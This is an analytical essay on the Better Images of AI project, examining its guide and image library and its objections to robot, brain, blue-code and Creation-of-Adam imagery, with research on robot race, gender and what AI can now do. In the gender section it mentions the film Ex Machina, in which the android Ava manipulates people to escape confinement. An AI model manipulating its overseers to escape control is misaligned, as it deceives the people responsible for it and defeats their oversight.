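# Better Images of AI's critique of robot, brain and science-fiction imagery

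## What is Better Images of AI, and what does it argue?

Better Images of AI is a non-profit collaboration, run from the UK, that objects to the humanoid robots, glowing brains and science-fiction scenes that usually illustrate news and reports about artificial intelligence. Its members argue that these pictures mislead the public about the technology. Since December 2021 the project has run a free online library of alternatives, and in 2023 it published a guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI.

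Better Images of AI objects mostly to stock images, which its guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), defines as "images collected in special databases for wide and generic use". An editor with an article about a new law on algorithms can search such a database and find an illustration within minutes. The image wasn't made for that article, and it may appear the next week beside an unrelated story. This does little harm for most subjects, because a stock photo of a hospital ward, for example, still shows a hospital ward.

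AI is harder to illustrate because there is so little to photograph. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is an enormous set of numbers running on computers in a warehouse. A photographer can capture the warehouse, a screen or the people who work there, but not the model. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, a piece about the Oxford design researcher Maggie Mustaklem, the journalist admits to having run robots and blue code alongside articles on AI, and explains that AI is hard to depict without settling for photos of screens.

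Even people who want better images can struggle to think of them. One Nigerian researcher told the guide's organisers about trying to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI: "I couldn't think of anything beyond brains and neurons and blue." Commissioning original art doesn't necessarily help, because media and technology companies often use the old tropes as inspiration for new work too, according to the project's launch announcement, reprinted by Price (2021) in *New Resource*. The project therefore treats bad AI images partly as a supply problem, which is why it set up a library as well as criticising existing images.

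### The people and the library

We and AI, a volunteer organisation in London, coordinates Better Images of AI. According to its directory entry on Mapping the Arts and Humanities, last updated in September 2026, We and AI was founded in 2020 and aims to increase public input into whether and how AI is used. Its founder, Tania Duarte, also co-founded Better Images of AI and wrote the guide with Kanta Dihal, who led the research behind it at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The other main partner is BBC R&D, the broadcaster's research and development arm, which contributed staff time, technical help with the website and more than a dozen images made with artists. The founding supporters included the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence.

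We and AI is a campaigning group with views on AI that go well beyond pictures. Its home page, *To increase public power in AI decision making*, also promotes an "AI Resist List" and a framework for challenging the idea that AI is inevitable. These wider views help explain why so many of the library's images are about labour, mining and corporate power, though they don't make the critique of robot pictures wrong.

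The library opened on 14 December 2021 with a few pictures, some about technologies such as computer vision and others about "click workers", the people who annotate the data that AI systems learn from. Anyone can download and reuse the images for free under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the artist. Chubb and Çetin, two of the project's advisors, explained on a London School of Economics blog in July 2022 that each image also comes with alt text, a written description for people who cannot see it.

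The library has grown in bursts. *Better Images of AI*, a public record of the project's main grant kept by the funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), gives 26 images at the time of the 2022 workshops and 36 a few months later. Another 30 followed in November 2023, one a day, with money from the BBC and AI4Media, a consortium with European Union funding. AIxDESIGN, a community of artists and technologists, then contributed a large batch of reworked old maps, paintings and photographs. Better Images of AI's *Images of AI library* page gives no total, but at least 19 of its pictures belong to that series. Eleven more came from an Irish scheme in which members of the public discussed AI in workshops and artists responded to the themes. If none of these counts overlap, the library holds close to a hundred images, which is a small number for a project that aims to replace the standard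 picture of AI.

Its reach is much harder to measure. UKRI's record lists *Time*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* among the users, and puts total uses at 261,000. That number deserves little trust because it comes from a Google News search for the project's name in March 2024, and Google's result counts are rough estimates. The record also states that every one of those pages displays an image from the library, which nobody can have checked. *The Bigger Picture* (2026), a paper on the Irish scheme, gives a smaller and more believable figure of more than 90 outlets that have reused the eleven Irish images. Other signs of influence wouldn't appear in download counts. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit in Washington, replaced a human-like picture of AI after reading the guide. Duarte told Wodecki, in *AI's image problem*, that some larger outlets now commission their own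 pictures using techniques from the library.

The project was still active in 2026. In February, Duarte spoke by video at FARI's workshop *Representing AI in Brussels* (2026), where participants remixed material from the city's heritage archives into pictures of AI that might be published under a free licence. The blog continues, and We and AI is building an annotated database of metaphors for AI, extending the critique from images to language.

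### How the guide came about

The guide is the fullest statement of the critique, and it came out of a year of conversations. The team held four online roundtables and four workshops, using a grant that the UK Arts and Humanities Research Council gave the University of Cambridge in 2022. More than 100 people from technology, media, education, research, policy and the arts took part.

At roundtables of up to 20 people, the organisers wanted to learn why people who use images of AI choose the ones they do, what reaction they hope for from their audience, and how the choice is made. At the workshops, they tested the 26 images then in the library. Participants considered which images met their needs, what purposes each could serve and what was missing. The gaps they named included images with people in them, images for children, and images of particular technologies such as biometrics, which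 identifies people by features such as their faces and fingerprints.

This is a sensible way to find out what the users of images want, and the answers are useful. The head of one AI company complained that the imagery "always separates us from the people we're trying to communicate with". A founder of another described seeing the same few pictures at every industry panel. Some people who sell AI seem to find the standard pictures a nuisance, as the technology's critics do.

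The meetings can't show how common such complaints are, because the participants were not a random sample. Chubb and Çetin's post, which also invited people to apply, described the research as an effort at "dismantling dangerous misconceptions" about AI. An editor who thought robot pictures were fine had little reason to sign up. At least five of the people the guide quotes came through the BBC, a partner in the project.

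The meetings also can't show how the pictures affect viewers, which is the bigger limit. Dihal and Duarte write on their opening pages that misleading images hinder understanding, damage trust and create fears of technologies that don't exist. Testing those claims would require showing different pictures to different groups of ordinary readers and measuring what each group then believed. Discussions among a hundred professionals can't provide that evidence, so the guide has to rely on research by others.

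The project did gather drawings from people outside the professions: at the 2022 Manchester Science Festival, the BBC partners asked children to draw what AI looks like and collected over a hundred pictures. But a child's drawing of a robot doesn't show whether the child got the idea from a news photo, a film or a toy.

### What the project claims

The argument has three main claims. The first is that the images mislead people about what AI is. Most AI is software that finds patterns in data and draws inferences from them. A picture of a robot suggests that the story is about robotics, and a glowing brain suggests a machine with something like a human mind. Chubb and Çetin give the example of LaMDA, a Google language model that a company employee declared sentient in 2022. LaMDA produced text and had no body, but much of the press illustrated the story with robots, most commonly the Terminator.

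The second claim is that these images leave out the people behind AI systems. A robot shown alone appears to act by itself, and the picture omits the company that built the system, the engineers, the data labellers and the manager who decided to use it. In its short public statement, Better Images of AI (2023) argues that pictures of sentient robots "mask the accountability of the humans actually developing the technology". It adds that the images can carry old assumptions about gender, ethnicity and religion, which can affect who seems to belong in the field.

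Third, the project holds that all this distorts public debate about the benefits and risks of AI. People expect too much of the technology or fear the wrong things, while its present effects on society and the environment get too little attention. Dihal and Duarte argue that people who don't understand what AI is cannot speak up for how it should or should not affect society.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Anyone can check the first, at least where it concerns accuracy, by comparing the picture with the technology, and the second by looking at who is in the frame. The third depends on what viewers take away. An editor could agree that the robot is a false picture of AI and still doubt that it fools anybody, much as nobody thinks a drawing of a piggy bank shows where a bank keeps its money. The project tends not to separate a picture's accuracy from its effect, and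 much of the disagreement over its critique comes from that.

### Four tests for a picture

From the discussions Dihal and Duarte drew four principles for judging an image, each with a question attached.

- **Honesty:** does the image show what the system can actually do, and nothing more?
- **Humanity:** does it show that people make AI, and make it for people? The image should show people working with the technology and should not make the technology itself look human.
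- **Necessity:** does the story need a picture of AI at all? The guide's example is farming, where an article about AI in agriculture should rely on pictures of agriculture at least as much.
- **Specificity:** which technology, use or effect is the story about? "AI" covers a great many things, and one android cannot stand for all of them.

One of the guide's examples is an article about medical AI illustrated with a humanoid robot wearing a stethoscope. The guide uses this example only when discussing honesty, but the picture does badly on the other three tests too.

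Suppose an article about software that looks for signs of cancer in breast scans is illustrated with a robot wearing a stethoscope. The software receives an image and returns a score or marks an area that looks suspicious, but the picture suggests a general-purpose mechanical doctor. Dihal and Duarte object that no such technology exists or is likely to, though the second half of that objection is a forecast and could prove wrong. On humanity, the robot has replaced the doctor, and the picture usually leaves out the patient and the people who labelled thousands of old scans so that the software could learn from them. On necessity, the article's real subject may be a shortage of radiologists, in which case a photo of a busy clinic would work without showing any AI. On specificity, the same robot could illustrate an article on drug discovery or a chatbot that books appointments, so readers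 learn nothing from it about this particular article.

A picture that meets Better Images of AI's criteria could show a radiologist at a screen, looking at a breast scan on which the software has outlined one small area. The reader can see the scan that goes in, the outline that comes out and the person who decides what to do about it. The drawback is that it is a photo of a screen, which is what editors use robot pictures to avoid.

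The library's artists mostly use metaphor instead. One picture shows ghostly hands holding a rock with circuit patterns in it, to suggest the metals that go into computers. Another shows explorers hauling each other over a crevasse full of wires. These are more interesting than a radiologist's desk, but they do not literally show what any system can do "and nothing more", so the project evidently doesn't apply its honesty test strictly. In practice, it seems to rule out pictures that readers might take literally and be misled by, which is a reasonable rule but looser than the one in the guide.

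The principles can also conflict. One journalism professor at the roundtables said that pictures should show the truth, which is that "the human is always in the loop". That may be so in the breast-scan example. But if a hospital let the software clear some scans without a doctor looking at them, the picture of the radiologist at the screen would meet the humanity principle but not the honesty one, because it would suggest a check that no longer took place. An honest picture of that system would still include people, such as the patient, but not a doctor looking at her scan.

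## Which images does it object to, and why?

Dihal and Duarte list eight things to avoid in pictures of AI: blue colour schemes, falling code, borrowings from science fiction, brains, anthropomorphism, white men in suits, white robots, and versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. They explain each one briefly and cite research for only half. A single picture often includes several of these. In her Reuters Institute interview, Mustaklem mentions robots touching a screen of blue code, an image that combines at least three.

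### Blue, code and science fiction

The typical blue picture shows something pale and glowing, such as circuit lines or a face, against a dark blue background. Dihal and Duarte write that people in the Global North have associated blue with technological progress since the nineteenth century. They object that blue can also seem male, clinical and distant. Citing the philosopher Alberto Romele, they add that it "nudges people towards acceptance and resignation".

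The objection to blue is the weakest on the list. Banks and the United Nations use blue too, and Dihal and Duarte offer no evidence that it makes anyone resigned to them. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile article about research on AI images, gives the more mundane explanation that white and yellow stand out well against blue, as designers of coats of arms have known for centuries. The project doesn't seem to forbid blue either, since Duarte and Catherine Breslin made a picture for the library in which clouds of shiny silicon float across a blue background.

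Descending code is the glowing text that falls down the screen in *The Matrix* (1999) and its sequels. Dihal and Duarte object that it evokes a story in which AI has enslaved humanity for people who recognise the films, and shows everyone else symbols they can't read. The second objection would apply equally to a photo of real program code, which most readers can't read either, though the photo would at least show accurately how people write software.

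The science-fiction entry covers general props such as flying cars and spaceships, and images borrowed from *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Minority Report*. The Terminator's red-eyed metal skull is a typical example. Dihal and Duarte object that twentieth-century science fiction has shaped what people expect of AI more than any single existing technology has. They give no source for this claim, which was easier to believe in 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people, than it is now.

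Films are probably not the style's only origin. Mustaklem thinks it developed in the computer graphics of the late 1980s and early 1990s, largely apart from AI research. The graphics then became more lifelike, but nobody rethought what they should show. She adds that she hasn't looked deeply into the history.

### Brains, thinkers and men in suits

The brain picture usually shows a glowing brain, often with one half made of circuits. Better Images of AI objects that this picture leads people to think machines can do, or soon will do, anything a human brain can.

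Anthropomorphism covers any picture that gives AI a human form, such as a robot deep in thought or solving equations on a blackboard. Dihal and Duarte object that this hides the people responsible for the system. *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, an AI Myths web page on misleading pictures of AI, collects some of the sillier examples, such as robots typing on keyboards, using calculators and wearing headphones in call centres.

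The man in the suit typically stands in an office and taps a floating diagram. The image seems to come from ordinary business photography rather than film. Dihal and Duarte object that it stereotypes who controls AI and leaves out developers, data labellers and rare-earth miners. They also complain that these pictures are about power rather than what AI does. This conflicts with the project's complaint that robot images hide the people in charge, since a suited executive is at least one of those people.

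### White robots

The objection to white robots has the most scholarship behind it. The typical picture shows a glossy white plastic figure with a smooth face and visible joints. Dihal and Duarte object that images of robots that are white in colour, ethnicity or both link intelligence with being white, and so act as a barrier to diversity in AI. Dihal had already made this argument at length with her Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave in *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020), where they claim that most portrayals of AI are "White" in ethnicity, "white" in colour, or both.

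Cave and Dihal looked at four kinds of material. They discuss real humanoid robots, including Sophia, a talking head and torso with the face of a White woman, and the white plastic robots Nao and Pepper. Chatbots and voice assistants have no skin colour, so for these they consider accent and dialect. They repeat a story about a member of Apple's Siri team who asked whether the assistant would handle African American English. His boss answered that Apple products were "for the premium market". They also list many film and television characters played by White actors, including the Terminator, RoboCop and the replicants of *Blade Runner*, and name a few recent exceptions such as *Westworld*.

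To examine stock images, they ran two Google image searches on 13 April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories wouldn't affect the results. The top results for "artificial intelligence" were mostly brains and circuits, but two showed human hands, both White, and two showed humanoid robots, both white. White machines dominated the results for "artificial intelligence robot".

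The first search produced only four relevant pictures, which is weak evidence, and a search for robots will obviously return robots. But real humanoid robots, at least, are mostly white. Sparrow (2019), in *Do robots have race?*, examined a photographic database of humanoid robots from around the world. Of the 125 that looked reasonably human, 90 were mostly or entirely white, and only three were mostly black or brown.

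Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. The simplest is that designers and film-makers, who are mostly White, treat White as the default for a human being, so they make human-like machines White without deciding to. Cave and Dihal don't think this is enough, because the same industry has often given aliens the features of other races and could have done the same with androids. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, comes from the planet Mongo but is an East Asian stereotype.

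Their second explanation is that Western culture has long credited White people with intelligence, professional standing and power, the same qualities machines have in stories about AI. On this view, a White audience can imagine a superior machine taking over only if it looks like a White man, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The third is that white robot servants let White people imagine a life of leisure without people of colour, even as staff.

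The comparison with aliens is a good argument against the simple explanation, but it does little to establish the other two. Cave and Dihal call their methods qualitative and write that all three readings need further investigation. The third is particularly hard to distinguish from the more ordinary idea that people who sell household robots want them to look clean.

They also infer three harms. Pictures that link intelligence with Whiteness could influence who applies for AI jobs and whom managers hire. People might defer even more to a machine's decision when the machine seems White and the person it concerns is not. Public debate could also focus on how AI affects White middle-class professionals, when marginalised groups are likely to suffer more.

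None of this comes from observing people who had seen the pictures, and the article's wording is suitably cautious. It says the first harm "could" happen and introduces the second with "might speculate". The University of Cambridge's announcement of the article changes "could" to "will", saying that people of colour will find it harder to get ahead in the field because AI seems White. The guide states without qualification that the pictures "serve as a barrier", and its only source for that is the 2020 article.

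### Is white plastic just white plastic?

Quillette's article objects that white is a common colour for plastic and is no more a sign of race on a robot than on a bathtub or a fridge. It also counts the pictures in Cave and Dihal's article and finds only 39. It unfairly complains that Cave and Dihal left out the androids of *Westworld*, which they do mention. For *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, Ackerman (2018) asked several companies why their home robots were white, and they answered that white fits in best with people's decor. Sparrow suspects that engineers simply want their machines to look futuristic, and that they got their idea of what the future looks like from science fiction.

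Cave and Dihal had answered the objection before Quillette raised it. They argue that in a society that sorts people by race, making a machine look human generally means giving it a race too. They cite experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, including Sparrow, recoloured pictures of the Nao robot to match the skin of White and Black people in photos. When asked for the robot's race, between 53% and 70% of participants gave the one that matched its colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

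This is weaker support than it looks. Bartneck's team used skin colours, so the result doesn't show how people see ordinary white plastic, and asking about a robot's race suggests that it has one. Sparrow gives a more striking example, Rastus, a robot that Westinghouse toured around the United States in the 1930s. It had black rubber skin and cotton overalls, and a newspaper called it a "Realistic Mechanical Negro", so its colour was clearly not a neutral product choice. But Rastus also had caricatured features and a costume, which the usual stock robot lacks.

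The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A company can choose white to match a customer's furniture, and the customer can still see the robot as racially White. The designer's motive therefore doesn't show how viewers see the robot, which only experiments on viewers can establish.

The most direct test of whether a robot's colour affects how intelligent it seems found no statistically significant difference. In *Evaluating techniques of artificial intelligence for social robots* (Barfield, 2025), 27 people recruited through social media, 21 of them men, viewed still pictures of a black and a white humanoid robot online. Each robot appeared with four different descriptions of its abilities, some spoken and some written, and every participant rated the robot's intelligence on a seven-point scale for all eight combinations. Spoken descriptions made the robot seem more intelligent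 than written ones did.

That result is some evidence against the claim that white robots lead people to associate intelligence with being white. But the study, which Barfield calls exploratory, had only 27 participants, too few to rule out a small effect. Everyone also rated both robots, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and evened out their scores.

A much larger study, *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025), found that colour does matter when people choose a robot for a job. It included two experiments with 1,038 Americans. In the first, 421 of them picked robots for four workplaces from a line-up in four skin tones, silver and teal. For the hospital, 28% chose the lightest skin tone and 4% the darkest. For the construction site, 9% chose the lightest and 19% the darkest. About half of all choices were silver or teal.

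In *Why That Robot?*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) sorted more than 4,000 of the participants' explanations and found that most were practical. People said that white looked cleaner in a hospital, for example, and that brown hid the dirt on a building site. Only about 1% mentioned identity or stereotypes. The second experiment, where the scenes included a human worker, gives reason to doubt these explanations. More people picked the dark robot for the sports field after seeing a Black athlete than after seeing an Asian one, although the field was no dirtier.

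Other studies found little or no racial bias toward robots. Bartneck's team had also shown that people in a video game treated dark robots with the same bias as Black human targets, shooting armed ones faster. According to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, the bias disappeared when the team added a brown robot. The magazine also describes a 2022 experiment by Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban in which a robot's skin tone had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Bartneck now warns against taking the argument too far, saying that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine."

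A robot's colour can carry racial meaning, at least for Americans asked to match robots to jobs. But this falls far short of showing that a picture of a white robot above a news story discourages anyone from a career in AI.

Changing a white robot's colour doesn't solve the problem. Sparrow had pointed out that robots usually appear as servants, so a Black robot would repeat an old racist picture of servitude. Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, consider three ways out of this dilemma. Designers could avoid human-like machines, writers could openly criticise the stereotyped roles, or film-makers could cast people of colour as powerful and intelligent AIs, as Netflix did with Anthony Mackie's android soldier in *Outside the Wire*. The guide takes only the first option, which makes its entry on white robots nearly redundant, because an editor who avoids humanoid robots will already avoid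 most white ones.

### Gendered robots

Dihal and Duarte cover gendered robots in one sentence under anthropomorphism, writing that making AI look human means assigning it a gender and an ethnicity, "which leads to stereotyping". Ethnicity also has its own entry but gender doesn't, which is a little odd because the gendered pictures are often much cruder.

AI Myths gives several examples of sexualised robot imagery. The publisher Pelican Books advertised a "mythbusting guide to AI" with a picture of a female robot with breasts and a seductive look, carrying the book on a silver platter. A news outlet covered a study of whether people react differently to black and white robots, and illustrated it with two robots that had breasts and toned stomachs. Another picture shows a robot with a stethoscope next to a half-naked woman. AI Myths recommends not giving robots breasts unless the article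 is about a robot that has them. It concedes that this may not be the most serious form of gender discrimination in AI, but says it could be the easiest to stop.

Gender and race also interact in these images. Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021), a response to Cave and Dihal, called for more attention to this interaction. They agreed, and gave the example of the film *Ex Machina* (2014), in which an inventor builds a series of female androids. Ava, who is White, is eloquent and clever enough to manipulate her way to freedom. Kyoko, who looks East Asian, is a silent servant whom the men treat as sexually available, and an earlier Black android appears without a head. The film may well be criticising its inventor rather than sharing his tastes, but a stock picture of a robot waitress has no plot to show that criticism is intended.

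Treating gender as a by-product of anthropomorphism works as a practical rule, since avoiding humanoid robots also avoids sexualised ones. It works less well as an explanation, because a robot can look human without having breasts, and adding them is a separate choice.

### The touching hands

Some images of AI adapt Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, the Sistine Chapel ceiling painting in which God reaches out to give life to the first man. They usually show only two hands with their fingertips almost touching, one human and the other robotic or made of glowing dots. Dihal and Duarte object that these images make AI seem mystical, god-like and beyond human control, while also raising its developers to divine status.

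The critique relies here on Beth Singler's 2020 study of what she called the "AI Creation Meme". Singler collected 79 examples, 76 through Google image searches and three that she had come across elsewhere, including one from *Star Trek: Picard* and one from the European Commission's web page for its expert group on AI. Stock-image sellers supplied 38 of the 79. The rest came from various websites, and one Amazon seller offered the design on blackout curtains.

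Every human hand in the pictures was white. Only one picture showed a woman, and it appeared twice, once flipped. The AI hands were white plastic, metal or points of light, mostly on blue backgrounds, and a few of the human hands had a business-suit cuff. Many versions also had a small spark between the fingertips, which isn't in Michelangelo's painting. Singler connects the spark with *Frankenstein* and with eighteenth-century experiments in which electricity made dead frogs twitch.

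Singler also found that the AI is on the left, in Adam's place, in 53 of the pictures and on the right, in God's, in the other 26. The guide's objection combines two complaints, which apply to different pictures. Only the smaller group literally puts AI in the position of a god, while the larger group puts the human there, which fits the complaint about developers. Singler thinks designers mostly choose the sides for how they look.

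Her collection is good evidence of what the motif contains and how far it has spread beyond religious settings. But she describes it as an indicative sample and interprets the pictures herself, so it can't show whether readers who see the two hands on a consultancy's website think of God. Of the eight entries, this is one where the resemblance to the source is beyond dispute, and where the picture's relevance to most stories about AI is hardest to see.

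### The same pictures in green

Image-makers also adapt these tropes to new subjects. In 2025 Laura Martínez Agudelo, who teaches at a French university, published a study of 100 pictures from seven search engines about ecology and digital technology, though not specifically AI. She sorted them into five types: plants growing out of devices, the Earth as a glowing ball, nature seen through a screen, icons such as a green power button, and a smaller group that drew attention to labour, mining or greenwashing. She mainly objects that most of the pictures make technology and nature seem to fit together without harm, and leave out electronic waste and the use of water and energy.

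Martinez Agudelo (2026), in *Everything, eco-where, AI at once?*, extends this to pictures of AI and the environment. She finds almost the same categories there, along with green versions of familiar AI tropes: green robots, mechanical green hands, hands made of grass, mechanical trees and descending green code, which was already that colour in *The Matrix*. The post gives no counts for the AI pictures, so it shows that these variations exist but not how common they are.

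A list of things to avoid can miss these pictures. An editor who followed the guide strictly would reject a blue brain but could accept a green tree made of circuits, which breaks none of the eight rules. Readers would learn just as little from the tree about what the AI system does, and it may mislead them more than the brain if the article is about the electricity that data centres use.

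## Do the images mislead about what AI is, who makes it and what to fear?

A picture of a robot can misrepresent AI by giving it a body or abilities it doesn't have. Better Images of AI usually makes both criticisms together, but only the one about the body has held up well since 2023.

*Can AI Visuals Move Away from Blue Brains and Cyborgs?* (Mustaklem, 2024) compares putting a picture of a robot above an article on generative AI (software that produces text or pictures) to putting a picture of a pear above an article about apples. Mustaklem writes that the pear would confuse readers.

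A picture of a pear on an article about apples probably wouldn't mislead readers. They know what an apple looks like, so most would blame a careless editor and read on. A large language model doesn't look like anything, so readers have nothing to compare a picture of a robot with. If anything, this makes the robot worse than the pear, because fewer people will notice the mistake.

She told the Reuters Institute that "AI" covers everything from advanced language models to what are basically Excel spreadsheets. She advises journalists to work out which technology an article is about before they look for a picture, and to ask the writer for keywords. This is sensible, since a robot would suit very few of the technologies called AI.

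### The robot at the blackboard

The criticism that these images exaggerate AI's abilities is less convincing now than when it was made. Dihal and Duarte object to the robot at the blackboard partly because it leads people to expect human-like intelligence, or even superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), very soon. They write that AI technologies are "highly specialised", and that AI does not "think" because it is "a programme executing algorithms".

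"Highly specialised" was a fair description of spam filters and programs that read breast scans, but already a poor one of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about seven weeks before the date on the guide's screenshot of Google Images. A single general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax form. Mustaklem made a similar mistake when she told the Reuters Institute that most AI was still machine learning, "which is considered narrow AI". Machine learning is a way of building systems, including the most general models, while "narrow" describes how few things a system can do.

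In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

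AI can now solve very hard maths problems, but it doesn't do so as a robot writing on a blackboard, as some pictures show. An image of falling code would give a better idea of what a 17-million-line proof looks like.

The point about thinking doesn't justify the objection. Philosophers disagree about whether a program could think, and calling AI a program that executes algorithms doesn't settle the question. That description also leaves out what the program can do, which is mostly what readers need to know from a news story.

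Dihal and Duarte apply their honesty test only to pictures that exaggerate what AI can do, which was the more likely mistake in 2023. But an editor who illustrated the Riemann proof with a pocket calculator would also mislead readers. The test needs to cover pictures that understate what AI can do too, and editors would have to judge pictures against AI as it is when they publish.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

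Dihal and Duarte also wrote that even when a robot does use AI, it "tends not to look human at all". This is still true of most robots, but there are many more exceptions now. *Humanoide Roboter* (2026), a picture series from the German news broadcaster n-tv, describes humanoids being tested in car plants, logistics companies and homes. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, estimates just over 16,000 for the quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

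Few of these machines do what the robots in stock images do. Counterpoint found that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes most current humanoids as either research and showpiece machines or early factory and warehouse robots. The main photo in n-tv's series shows Tesla's Optimus robot handing out popcorn at a Christmas market stall in a Berlin shopping mall.

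An article about Optimus should have a photo of Optimus, so the guide's advice against pictures of humanoid robots needs an exception. The photo can still mislead. Modern Robotics & A.I. warns that real footage rarely shows what a robot can do "on an ordinary Tuesday, unaided, when nobody is filming".

A picture of a robot is as misleading above an article about chatbots as it was in 2023, because a chatbot that answers tax questions still has no body. But Mustaklem's remark that there are "no robots anywhere near large language models" is becoming less true, since Amazon now runs a 62-billion-parameter model, as large as many language models, on 500 robots.

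### The people outside the frame

The project's second claim is that showing a robot acting alone hides the people responsible for it. Dihal and Duarte write that such pictures suggest AI acts "independently and of its own free will", and cite a 2018 keynote by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. In the one-page published version, *The Moral, Legal, and Economic Hazard of Anthropomorphising Robots and AI*, Bryson argues that identifying too closely with AI makes it harder to form coherent AI policy, which isn't quite Dihal and Duarte's argument.

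She comes much closer in an interview, Robohub's *How do we regulate robo morality*, where she argues that giving AI moral status creates a moral hazard, meaning it is likely to make people do the wrong thing. If people treat the system as responsible for its actions, its manufacturers, builders and operators can escape their own responsibility. She thinks this is particularly obvious with military weapons, where blame is already hard to divide. Politicians have taken the idea of responsible robots seriously. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause.

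For a stock image to shield a company from blame, a reader would have to take the picture as a sign that the AI system acts for itself, conclude that the system could deserve blame, and then blame its owner less. This could happen, but companies have simpler ways to avoid responsibility. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data workers* (2024), the sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli describes Kenyan workers who had reviewed disturbing material for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. Some developed such severe post-traumatic stress that they could no longer work. When they demanded compensation, Sama replied that the material came from OpenAI, and OpenAI replied that it hadn't hired them.

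The claim is stronger as a simple observation that data workers almost never appear in the usual pictures of AI. Miceli cites a World Bank estimate of between 150 and 430 million data workers worldwide. Even the low end of this very wide range is more than twice the population of the UK. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* describes their work as repetitive, precarious and often badly paid.

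Better Images of AI tries to put human labour, power and resource extraction back into pictures of AI. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the project and its partners commissioned 14 images on these subjects, which are presented in AI4Media's *Better Images of Responsible AI*. The collage duo Anne Fehres and Luke Conroy contributed *Humans Do The Heavy Data Lifting* and *Hidden Labour of Internet Browsing*, among other works shown in AIxDESIGN's *Better Images of Responsible AI*. The illustrator Clarote made a set of three, including *Labour/Resources*. An earlier photo by Catherine Breslin shows a block of silicon. AIhub's *Illustrating the materiality of AI* (2022) explains that manufacturers slice such blocks into wafers for processors, so "mining" in AI is more than a metaphor.

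It is less clear what people would learn from these pictures without a caption. The brief for Clarote, in AIxDESIGN's *ARTIST LOG Clarote for Better Images of AI commission*, asked for something "clearly about AI" and "semi-self-explanatory". Clarote found the web of people and resources behind AI extremely difficult to portray, and Fehres and Conroy wrote that their research kept ending in "a messy bunch of thoughts". Jazmin Morris photographed a woman with cornrows and a model of a neural network made from braided hair. Few readers would guess that the hours spent on the hair stand for hidden labour.

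Hanna Barakat's *Weaving Wires* pictures, also in the Better Images of AI library, show Navajo women weaving and mending computers. They mean much more to someone who knows that Fairchild Semiconductor employed hundreds of Navajo women to assemble chips in New Mexico in the 1960s and 1970s. Breslin's picture needs the least explanation because it is a photo of the silicon itself.

### Which men in suits?

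The guide complains that pictures of men in suits are about power, but this conflicts with the project's own library and with its wish to show who is responsible for AI. Clarote's *Power/Profit*, which Wodecki reproduces, is almost entirely about power. It shows men in suits around a table, people on a production line and huge hands controlling the scenes.

*Time* magazine's cover on the "architects of AI", its Person of the Year for 2025, helps show what is wrong with stock images of AI. It puts AI executives on a steel beam high above a city, imitating a famous 1932 photo of construction workers having lunch. The Wire's *The vision and visualisation of AI's architects* complains that the executives appear "divorced from the very labour networks that sustain their industry". The art site Abirpothi refers generally to critics who think the cover turns a tribute to working-class courage into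 a celebration of tech power.

Both complaints are reasonable. But the people on the cover are real and recognisable, so readers can learn from it who runs some of the main AI companies. The man in a stock image is a photographic model who isn't responsible for the technology.

The problem with stock photos of people in suits is therefore mostly their anonymity, which the library's pictures of workers share. A picture that can go above any article is poorly suited to accusing Sama or OpenAI of something in particular. Google DeepMind has commissioned a picture of data labelling for its *Visualising AI* project, with a note that the labour is "often undervalued". If a leading AI developer is happy to publish such a picture, generic images of labour probably don't put much pressure on anyone. The researcher Dominik Vrabič Dežman has called for images of named infrastructure companies instead,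 and an ordinary news photo of a company's headquarters can already do some of this.

### The wrong fears

Third, Dihal and Duarte claim that humanoid robots "sow misplaced fears about AI overthrowing or replacing humans", and that hints of superintelligence overshadow current concerns. Miceli makes the second point more angrily, accusing Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of two AI companies, of "crying about the existential risks of AI" while blocking every attempt at effective regulation.

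Researchers can measure whether attention to a distant danger reduces attention to working conditions or surveillance. But judging whether the fear of an AI takeover is misplaced requires a forecast about AI, and the guide supports its forecast mainly by citing limits on AI's abilities that have since weakened. People can reasonably disagree about that forecast, and a guide to choosing pictures is not well suited to settling it.

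The objection to pictures of armed androids is much stronger. Dihal and Duarte argue that these pictures give people the wrong idea of what lethal autonomous weapons look like. Someone who expects a metal soldier with a rifle may not think of a small drone that chooses its own target. Military humanoids may be on their way, since HumanoidMegaHub's headlines for December 2026 include a Chinese one, but a drone is still a better picture for most articles about autonomous weapons.

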